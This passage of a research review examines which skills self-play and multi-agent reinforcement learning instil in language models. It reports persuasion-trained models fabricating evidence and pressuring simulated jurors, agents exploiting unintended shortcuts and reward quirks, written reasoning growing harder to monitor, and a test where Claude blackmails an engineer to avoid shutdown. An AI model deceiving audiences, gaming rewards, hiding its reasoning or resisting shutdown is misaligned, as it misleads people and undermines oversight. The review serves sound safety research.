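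In the failed runs, noisy updates probably happened to make reasoning rare, and it then stayed rare because few games contained any reasoning to reinforce. Subtracting an average only reduces noise, so the reward favoured short replies no more in these runs than in the successful ones. This makes it less likely that the agents dropped reasoning because their reward didn't demand it.

### How much of the gain comes from the games

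If playing games mainly brings out step-by-step reasoning, other material that contains such reasoning should work about as well. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with much better controls. The researchers had a language model write 26 new two-player games. Together with the three from SPIRAL, these made 29 families and 336 variants. A second model wrote its own program for each new game from the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game for which the two programs gave different outcomes.

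In the first stage of training, a student model imitates Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself. Li's team compared this game data with three other kinds of material from the same teacher, using the same number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for each kind of reasoning data. The scores for Qwen3-4B-Base are averages over 13 tests.

| What the student imitates | Average score |
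|---|---|
| Nothing (the base model) | 45.5 |
| The teacher's moves in the new games, without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Its play in the three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Its solutions to non-game reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| Its play in the new games | 62.5 |

The new games raised the score by 17.0 points and the non-game problems raised it by 15.3, so the games themselves account for 1.7 points. The improvement clearly depends on the teacher's written reasoning, since copying the moves without it made the student far worse than before.

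The games had a larger advantage on Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM-4-9B, at a little over 3 points, but on Mistral-Nemo the non-game problems were better by 5.8 points. On mathematics, the game-trained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 and the student trained on non-game problems scored 40.6, even though 43 per cent of the non-game material was competition mathematics. Li and colleagues also point out that their games need no answer key, whereas they kept a non-game solution only if it matched a known answer.

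About 1,000 game records were enough to raise the score to 62.3, and adding more hardly helped. A thousand games are very few to learn mathematics from, but they may be enough to pick up a habit of working step by step. The variety of games mattered more than the number of records. With the number of records held constant, students that saw 4 families of games averaged 59.1, and those that saw 23 averaged 63.5.

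So far, nobody had rewarded the student for winning. That happens in the second stage, where it plays against itself. With hundreds of variants, each one comes up too rarely for a running average to be reliable, so Li and colleagues estimate the expected return as

b = (K · ȳ + κ · m) / (K + κ)

where ȳ is the average return of K other plays of the same game from the same side, m is a forecast based on the game's rules and size, and κ sets how much the forecast counts. In the main runs, both K and κ are typically 4. If the other plays average 0.5 and the forecast is 0.1, then b is 0.3. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is.

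Self-play with this baseline added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and between 0.3 and 2.8 for the other three models. With SPIRAL's own baseline, self-play on the three SPIRAL games added 1.9 points to a Qwen3-4B-Base student that had already imitated the teacher. The same kind of self-play added 10.5 points when Liu's team started from the base model. The two teams used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can get most of the benefit of self-play by copying a larger model's reasoning.

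### Habits that stay in the game

A model can also win by rules of thumb that are no use outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, give the example "King beats Queen". A reward for winning treats this rule exactly like a calculation of expected value if both win equally often. To favour reasoning that might transfer, Feng's team replaced the advantage A with

φ · A + 0.2 · ψ

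GPT-4 read a sample of the games and gave each one two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0, for reasoning tied to the game, to 1, for reasoning in general terms. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn.

In the first term, φ sets how strongly a win or loss affects the model's reasoning. When φ is 0, the outcome has no effect through this term. When φ is 1, a win has its full effect in making the reasoning that led to it more likely, and a loss has its full effect in making it less likely. Under this term, only winning makes abstract reasoning more common, and abstract reasoning that wins less often than average becomes rarer. The second term rewards good reasoning whether or not it wins.

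The new method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 10 to 20 per cent, and on the 2025 AIME from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. Each test has 30 questions, so each gain amounts to three questions. On AMC-23, another competition test, the score rose from 50 to 60 per cent. When Feng and colleagues trained the same base model with SPIRAL, it scored 45 per cent on AMC-23, lower than before training, whereas Liu's team had reported that SPIRAL raised the model's score on that test from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent.

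Five human judges also rated the new method's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's. But the method rewards this kind of reasoning directly, so the finding is consistent with every version of the minimum-skill claim. The results do support the idea that rewarding only winning does not remove game-specific habits.

### Selecting skills or creating them

One way to separate selecting from creating is to give the base model more attempts. Researchers measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If single attempts succeed with probability p, this is

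1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in one attempt out of ten. After training, it solves the first problem nine times out of ten and the second one never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10 to 45 per cent. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

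Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on models trained by *Absolute Zero* (2025), a method in which one model both invents programming problems and solves them. The trained models did better than their base models with few attempts and worse with many, though the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore not have reduced the range of problems the models could solve. But there was also no sign that it added new skills, which should have kept the trained models ahead at any number of attempts.

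Chae and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because such training can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. Taken literally, this limit is weak, since almost every answer has some probability. And a model that becomes reliable at one step can start to find solutions that need several such steps, just as agents that first practised the last round of rock-paper-scissors could then learn the earlier rounds. The evidence also comes from two small models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, so it doesn't establish what much longer training does to much larger ones.

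Part of the base model's success at high values of k, when it has many attempts at each question, may be luck. Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would answer a given question correctly at least once in 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time.

A more troubling result is that models such as Qwen2.5-Math could become much more accurate even when the reward was random or wrong. Shao and colleagues found this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. The first is 1 or 0 at random, the second is given only for incorrect solutions, and the third is given for agreeing with a wrong answer that most of the model's own attempts gave.

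None of these rewards can teach mathematics. The calculation in the first section implies that a random reward shouldn't change the model on average, because the updates it produces cancel out. However, the methods in these experiments clip large changes, as PPO does, and clipping can keep the updates from cancelling. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. If the model's most likely way of answering is also its best, making it answer that way more consistently raises its score.

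Another explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the unreliable results to test questions leaking into the models' earlier training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that uninformative rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. On either account, the improvement is evidence of what the model had already stored, with almost no bearing on what the reward demanded.

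These findings make it harder to interpret any score that rises after reward training, especially for Qwen models. The same effect probably doesn't explain all of SPIRAL's gains, because Octothinker, from the Llama family, gained 8 points, and training against a random opponent made models worse. But results against a random opponent still depend partly on how well the model plays. A cleaner control would keep self-play but choose the winner by coin toss. If mathematics scores still rose, competition would have contributed little to the gains.

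### When one agent does all the work

A reward can also leave existing skills unused. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two copies of a model solve mathematics problems together. One copy, the planner, breaks the problem into steps, and the other, the reasoner, carries them out. Both receive the same reward, which depends only on the final answer.

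To measure how much each copy contributed, the researchers hid one of its messages from the next step and recorded how much the model's predictions for that step changed. Before training, both copies had considerable influence. During training, the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero. It gave blank replies or repeated what the planner had written, and the planner did nearly all the work. Zhang and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem.

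Although the reward required only a correct answer, not work from both agents, the pair would have earned more if both had worked. The lazy reasoner is therefore a less clear example of agents learning the minimum than it appears. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for systems built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Planner and reasoner, untrained | 50.2 |
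| Planner and reasoner, trained with ReMA | 52.0 |
| One model working alone, trained on the same kind of reward | 55.1 |
| Planner and reasoner, trained with Zhang's changes | 58.4 |

So the pair stopped short of what the reward made worthwhile. (On one test, MATH500, ReMA training even lowered the score from 75.0 to 74.4, though that is a difference of only three questions out of 500.)

Zhang's team blames the way ReMA divides each turn's weight in the training update by the number of turns in the conversation, which is meant to stop long conversations from dominating. Each turn in a successful two-turn conversation therefore gets a weight of 1/2, compared with only 1/4 in a successful four-turn conversation. Lazy conversations tend to be short, so training appears to favour them.

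This explanation is incomplete. By the same arithmetic, a failed two-turn conversation gets a push of −1/2 per turn and a failed four-turn conversation gets −1/4, so training punishes short failures harder, although Zhang and colleagues state the opposite. If short and long conversations succeed equally often, the pushes cancel for both lengths, and dividing by the number of turns creates no preference on average. It can still speed up a shift towards short conversations if they do better early in training.

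The experiments still indicate that the division was partly to blame. When the researchers restored it in their improved system, the score on AMC-23 fell from 62.5 to 55.0, and scores on three other tests also fell. But removing the division did not fully eliminate the laziness. The researchers also had to reward contributions directly, by rewarding each message for influencing the next one and rewarding the reasoner for discarding its earlier work when this made a correct answer more likely.

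Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, met a similar problem on a larger scale. Its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a coordinator that splits a task into parts and gives them to sub-agents to work on in parallel. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the coordinator can create up to 100 sub-agents and learns through training when to create them.

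On its Kimi website, Moonshot says that such a coordinator tends to fall back to doing everything with a single agent, which the company calls serial collapse. It therefore trains the coordinator on

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf is the reward for the result, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish depends on how many of them finish their work. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much r_parallel and r_finish count.

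Moonshot describes serial collapse as a local optimum. This is plausible because a coordinator that is bad at delegating gains nothing from its first few attempts. The technology news site The Decoder reports that training encourages parallel work mainly in its early stages. Bansal's team similarly phased out its reward for standing up. If the coordinator keeps delegating after the bonus ends, delegation must increase the remaining reward, or at least not reduce it.

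A bonus for creating sub-agents can also lead a model to create useless ones. The survey describes a second safeguard, a measure called Critical Steps, which distinguishes real parallel progress from unnecessary activity. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept more sub-agents running at once than any other model tested, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This might be a lingering effect of the bonus, though the two models differ in many other ways.

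### Winning over an audience

A model that learns to persuade may also learn to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winning message. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

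Every prompt included an instruction to stay true to the source. The researchers used GPT-4o to check for false or misleading claims in the pitches and for invented numbers in the speeches and posts. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
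| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases and fell in the sixth. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look more consistent by pairing a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain increased deception by 5.7 per cent, which is within the noise. The paper also reports a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts.

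The result also depends on how the readers are defined. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by a short biography. Misleading sales pitches and populist speeches still became more common on average, but invented numbers in speeches did not. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts became slightly rarer.

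### Whether deception helped the models win

El and Zou call the deception a by-product. Strictly, a by-product is a trait that earns no reward itself but develops alongside a skill that does. Deception that helps win over readers would be part of the rewarded skill.

In the sales task, deception can't have been the main reason for the gains unless GPT-4o missed many false claims. If a pitch would otherwise win half the time, a false claim can raise its chance of winning by at most 50 percentage points. GPT-4o flagged 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama's pitches, so the flagged claims could explain at most 1.3 points of its 5.9-point gain. The same calculation gives at most 2.4 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. In the elections task, invented numbers could explain up to 3.2 points of Llama's 4.9-point gain, which is most of it.

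Deceptive messages may still have won more often than honest ones, in which case training would have selected them even if they added little to the total. The simulated readers saw only the messages, so inventing a number carried no penalty. Researchers could test this by deleting the false claim from a winning message and asking the same readers to choose again. If the message still won just as often, the claim would have been a by-product.

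Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrications easy to identify. The reward is the increase in a simulated juror's estimated probability of conviction over three rounds, plus a small amount for correct formatting.

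For a juror who started at 0.1, the largest possible shift is 0.9. Before training, Qwen3-4B achieved an average shift of 0.49 and Qwen3-8B one of 0.37, and after training both reached 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After controlling for differences between cases, prompts and models, Wei's team found that the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts included misrepresentation, pressure on the juror and fabrication, as well as some honest tactics, such as logical argument.

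The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of deceptive or coercive tactic used in a trial. Such tactics fell by more than half, but the average shift improved by only 26 to 27 per cent during training, compared with about 76 and 132 per cent without the penalty, as calculated from the figures above. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the prompts and the length of training also differed. Still, if the tactics were only a by-product, removing them should have had little effect on persuasion, but it reduced the gains considerably. The models lost less persuasive power when they first imitated honest arguments by GPT-5.4 mini, so part of the loss came from not having found good honest arguments.

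The results for bargaining are similar. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents trained only to maximise their own gains became tougher and less honest negotiators, with no reward for lying. But lying more does not always help. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested models in bidding games without training them. When the prompt expressly allowed deception, one group of models lied more and won 66 per cent of games, compared with 80 per cent when the prompt did not mention deception.

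One change in Wei's experiment looks more like a real by-product. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising fabricated claims, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial. The reward depended on the juror's belief, never on the model's own judgement of what was true. Wei and colleagues then added training in spotting fabrications, which made the models almost perfectly accurate. The models still used about as many deceptive and coercive tactics as before, so failing to recognise fabrications was probably not the main reason they used those tactics.

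## Predicting which capabilities training will produce

Researchers learned only after training that playing poker had improved a model's mathematics, and that persuading jurors had made other models worse at recognising fabrications. Developers would like to know about such effects before they pay for a training run, or at least before they release the model. They can try to prove what a task requires, look for the easiest way to earn the reward, or keep testing the agents as they train.

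### Proving what a task requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps must have learned a world model of its environment. This model estimates the probability of each possible next situation, given any current situation and action. Anyone with these estimates could simulate the environment.

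The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current situation in full.
- The agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can never be trapped.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.
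- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The last assumption concerns only how well the agent does. The proof therefore covers any network design and any training method.

To recover the model, a researcher gives the agent either-or goals and watches which option it pursues. Suppose a push gets a box up a ramp with probability 0.3, which the researcher doesn't know. The agent must push the box ten times, returning to the start after each push. It can aim for at most r successes or for more than r, and the researcher sets up the two options so that the agent's actions reveal its choice. When r is 2, a good agent aims for more than two successes, which happens 62 per cent of the time. When r is 3, it aims for at most three, which happens 65 per cent of the time. The researcher can work out from this switch that the probability is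 between 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306.

A less competent agent may switch in the wrong place, so the estimate P̂ is less accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Longest goals the agent can handle | Agent as good as possible (δ = 0) | Agent with a tenth of the best success rate (δ = 0.9) |
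|---|---|---|
| 11 sub-goals | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 101 sub-goals | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 sub-goals | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent that usually fails must still have an accurate model if it does even this well on very long goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the limit for the best agent in the middle row is 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability, so an agent can be very competent without having learned anything about the event.

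Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. Their best policy is to take the action most likely to reach the goal on the next step, whether it works 51 per cent of the time or 90. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about competence. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

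This complicates the minimum-skill claim, because the proof requires the agent to be good only at a small set of simple goals, yet the resulting model contains enough information to plan for any other goal in the same environment. The minimum skills that training demands may therefore be enough, in principle, for many tasks that earned no reward. However, the proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent can use it for anything else.

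### What other learning agents would change

The theorem concerns a single agent in an environment that doesn't change. In multi-agent training, the other agents keep learning, which changes the probabilities. Suppose a seeker reaches a hider's fort in 30 per cent of games before it learns to use ramps and in 70 per cent afterwards. A hider's model that was accurate before the change is now wrong, although the boxes and walls behave as before.

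If researchers freeze the other agents' weights and those agents react only to the current situation, the environment is stationary again and the theorem can apply. The model it guarantees would then cover the other agents' behaviour as well as the physics. But the proof gives no reason to expect a model of those particular agents to hold for different opponents.

The theorem also assumes that agents see their whole environment, but agents in hide-and-seek can't see behind walls. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The theorem is about agents with many goals, so it doesn't cover KataGo or the hiders, which each pursue one fixed goal. The XLand agents come closer because they received a new goal in each game, but one of them got trapped in a chasm, which breaks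 the assumption that an agent can always get back to where it was.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an animal that had to solve simple navigation tasks at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a world model. Such a model can also support planning and social reasoning, so theories that explain the evolution of these abilities by the demands of social life may be unnecessary. This directly challenges the theory, discussed by Leibo's team, that humans became intelligent by outwitting one another. But the theorem describes only what a competent agent must know. Competition might still matter a great deal to how an animal or a network becomes competent.

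For the same reason, a proof of this kind is more useful for ruling out capabilities than for predicting them. No training run will produce an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals in a part of the world whose behavior is impossible to learn. But even when that behavior can be learned, training may still fail to find the skill, as it did in many of the hide-and-seek runs.

### Listing the strategies that earn the reward

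A designer can also list the strategies that would earn the reward, estimate which is easiest to find, and predict that the agents will learn it. This works well in very small games. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which two agents move around an area with two marked regions, A and B. At every step, both agents receive the reward shown in the table.

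| | Second agent in A | Second agent in B | Second agent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent in A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent in B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three combinations of regions earn a reward, and this list is complete because the reward depends only on which region each agent is in. Across 50 training runs, the agents' main patterns of behaviour were exactly these three. The list can't be used to predict which of the three a particular run will reach.

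In a richer environment the list is much harder to complete. Suppose a designer wants two agents to learn to cooperate. Food lies behind a door that stays open while something presses on a plate at the other end of the room, and both agents earn a reward of 1 if either reaches the food. The designer thinks of two ways to reach it and has untrained agents play a million games to see how often each happens by chance. The counts here are invented, and the last row is a way the designer hasn't thought of.

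| Strategy | Successes in a million games | On the designer's list |
|---|---|---|
| One agent stands on the plate and the other walks through | 400 | Yes |
| An agent pushes a box onto the plate and walks through | 30 | Yes |
| An agent pushes a box against the door, which gives way | 2,000 | No |

The list leads the designer to predict cooperation. But the agents come across the weak door five times as often, so training probably reinforces that first. Once each agent can get the food this way in nearly every game, standing on the plate for a partner adds almost nothing to the reward, so training does very little to encourage cooperation.

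Leaving a strategy off the list makes the prediction wrong only if that strategy is easier to find than the ones listed. Omitted strategies are likely to be of this kind. Designers usually remove the easy shortcuts they notice, so most of the easy strategies that remain are ones they missed. OpenAI's team overlooked a strategy in this way when it expected ramp defence to be the last stage of hide-and-seek.

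A computer also cannot check every possibility. Two agents with five actions each have 25²⁰ joint action sequences over only 20 steps, or about 9 × 10²⁷. People narrow the search by thinking about what the objects are for, but this can miss unintended effects, such as a door breaking under a box.

The designer can find some of the strategies missing from the list by training the agents without the plate, which both listed strategies require. If the agents still reach the food, the list was incomplete.

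Even a complete list goes out of date, because the order of difficulty depends on what the agents already know. In a competitive game, the order also changes whenever an opponent learns a new counterstrategy.

### When the reward curve hides a change

If researchers can't reliably predict which skills training will produce, they can watch for new ones as they appear. The reward curve, which plots average return against training time, may not reveal them, because it can stay smooth while behaviour changes completely.

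Omidshafiei and colleagues show this with three agents that start at the centre of a field and earn reward for climbing any of three equally distant hills. Two of their 50 training runs ended with similar returns. One agent behaved the same way in both, but the other two went to different hills.

Behaviour can also change within a run. In one run of the game with regions A and B, one agent settled on a region while its partner switched back and forth. This can happen because, if the first agent stays in A, its partner earns 1 in either region and so has no incentive to prefer one. The reward curve would hardly change, apart from short dips while the partner crosses over.

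A new skill can also make a large difference in one situation but be used too rarely to show up in the average win rate. If an agent learns to handle a situation that comes up in one game out of a hundred, and now wins 80 per cent of those games instead of 20, its overall win rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. If it wins about half its games overall, detecting that rise at two standard errors takes about 56,000 games before the change and another 56,000 after it.

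Omidshafiei and colleagues also cite OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, whose behaviour changed substantially while their reward curve stayed smooth, though in Kanitscheider and Edwards's simpler version the reward did rise and fall with each stage. A jump in the curve is therefore worth investigating, but its absence is only weak evidence that agents have learned nothing new.

### Behaviour, internal activity and unfamiliar tasks

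Omidshafiei's team developed a method that finds patterns in recorded games without using the reward. One network compresses each recording into a few numbers that describe the group's behaviour and a few more for each agent. A second network is trained to reproduce the agents' actions from those numbers and the situation at each step. Games played in a similar style get similar numbers, so new behaviour should appear as a new cluster.

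The researchers recorded 100 games from each of four saved stages of hide-and-seek, from running and chasing to ramp defence, and clustered them without labels. The clusters matched the stages well. The ramp-defence games were closer to the fort-building games than to the ramp-use games, perhaps because the seekers can't easily find the hiders when there is fort building or ramp defence.

OpenAI chose these stages because people could already see the difference between them. The test therefore shows that the method can recover known changes, but it is less clear how well the method would find a change that nobody had noticed. The method can also miss changes that happen between two saved copies. Ramp defence followed ramp use so quickly that a team saving its agents every 50 million games could easily have missed the period in between.

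Probes, simple classifiers like the one in the visual hide-and-seek experiment, use the network's internal activity instead. They can reveal knowledge that the agent doesn't yet act on. To test whether the agent uses that knowledge, researchers can alter the corresponding activity and see whether the agent behaves as if the world had changed. But they have to decide what to look for, and Richens and colleagues point out that it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the agent or in the probe. A probe may also need refitting whenever training changes the weights.

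With language models, researchers can also read the written reasoning, though this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team at Anthropic now works more on monitoring internal activity directly.

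Researchers can also test each saved copy on tasks left out of training. This can show roughly when a general ability appeared, but each task reveals only the abilities it requires. All these measurements describe only skills that already exist, so for most of the long period before box surfing appeared, tests would probably have supported the designers' belief that the hide-and-seek agents had finished learning.

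### The expected shortage of environments

In 2020, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* predicted that environments leading straightforwardly to general intelligence would be rare. Language models have since developed a much broader range of skills than the game-playing agents of that time had.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. In November, it showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, which is usually done by specialised biology models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

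These models have strengths and weaknesses, but they are far less specialized than a Go program that can only play Go. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's capabilities index and scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Training on human text led to broad abilities without anybody designing a world for the purpose. This is strong evidence against the forecast that progress would have to wait for better environments. Environments that produce broad abilities could still be rare, since it took a great many intelligent people to produce that text.

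AI agents may lack some of the skills that open-ended tasks require. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on these tasks and on tasks with easily checked results. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test.

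Epoch AI, a research group, tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65 per cent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A developer with only the benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

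The claim that skills work only where they earned reward may explain why models do better at proofs and code than at open-ended work. A program can check a proof or run code, so training can reward correct results millions of times. Nobody can write a program that reliably recognises a good research plan, so training has to rely on an imperfect judge, and a model may learn to satisfy that judge rather than to plan well. On this view, environments that accurately reward open-ended work are now the scarce ones.

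The gap has other possible explanations. Open-ended tasks might be harder even with a perfect reward, because they are often longer and require more background. Hong and colleagues also point out that benchmarks often compare new models with old ones, whereas Epoch compared them with people, and that developers sometimes train for the benchmarks. The gap may also be temporary. Anthropic's best result rose by about 17 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, if the October and November scores are comparable. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same open-ended tasks, one with careful expert grades and the other with a cheap automatic judge. If the first improved much more on new tasks, the quality of the reward would be an important part of the problem.

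### How far trained conduct spreads

Developers also need to predict how a model will choose to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this using fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

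| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of this material | About 85 million | 1% |
| Good advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last kind of material looks least like the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet a small amount of it worked as well as 28 times as much material built to resemble the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of the model's conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the tests.

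Training on material similar to a test can therefore invalidate the test, because the score improves much more than the behavior it was meant to measure. Kutasov and colleagues also note that developers can't list every situation in which a model might misbehave, much as the designer of a multi-agent environment can't list every strategy agents might learn.

The researchers suspect that where safety training leaves gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 did behave worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This suggests that the training partly selects among characters the model can already play, just as self-play seems to select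 habits of reasoning.

More varied training data also helped. When the researchers added descriptions of software tools to training conversations, the model's conduct in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were never useful in those conversations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, adds that models that started reward training with better conduct stayed ahead throughout.

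Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Lindsey describes what often happens across such efforts, while Kutasov's best results came from selected training material on older models. Most of Kutasov's experiments also trained the model to imitate good answers instead of rewarding it.

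Kutasov's team was surprised that the closely matched examples had so little effect and that the advice had so much. Ranking the training materials by how closely they resembled the tests would have nearly reversed their actual order of effectiveness.
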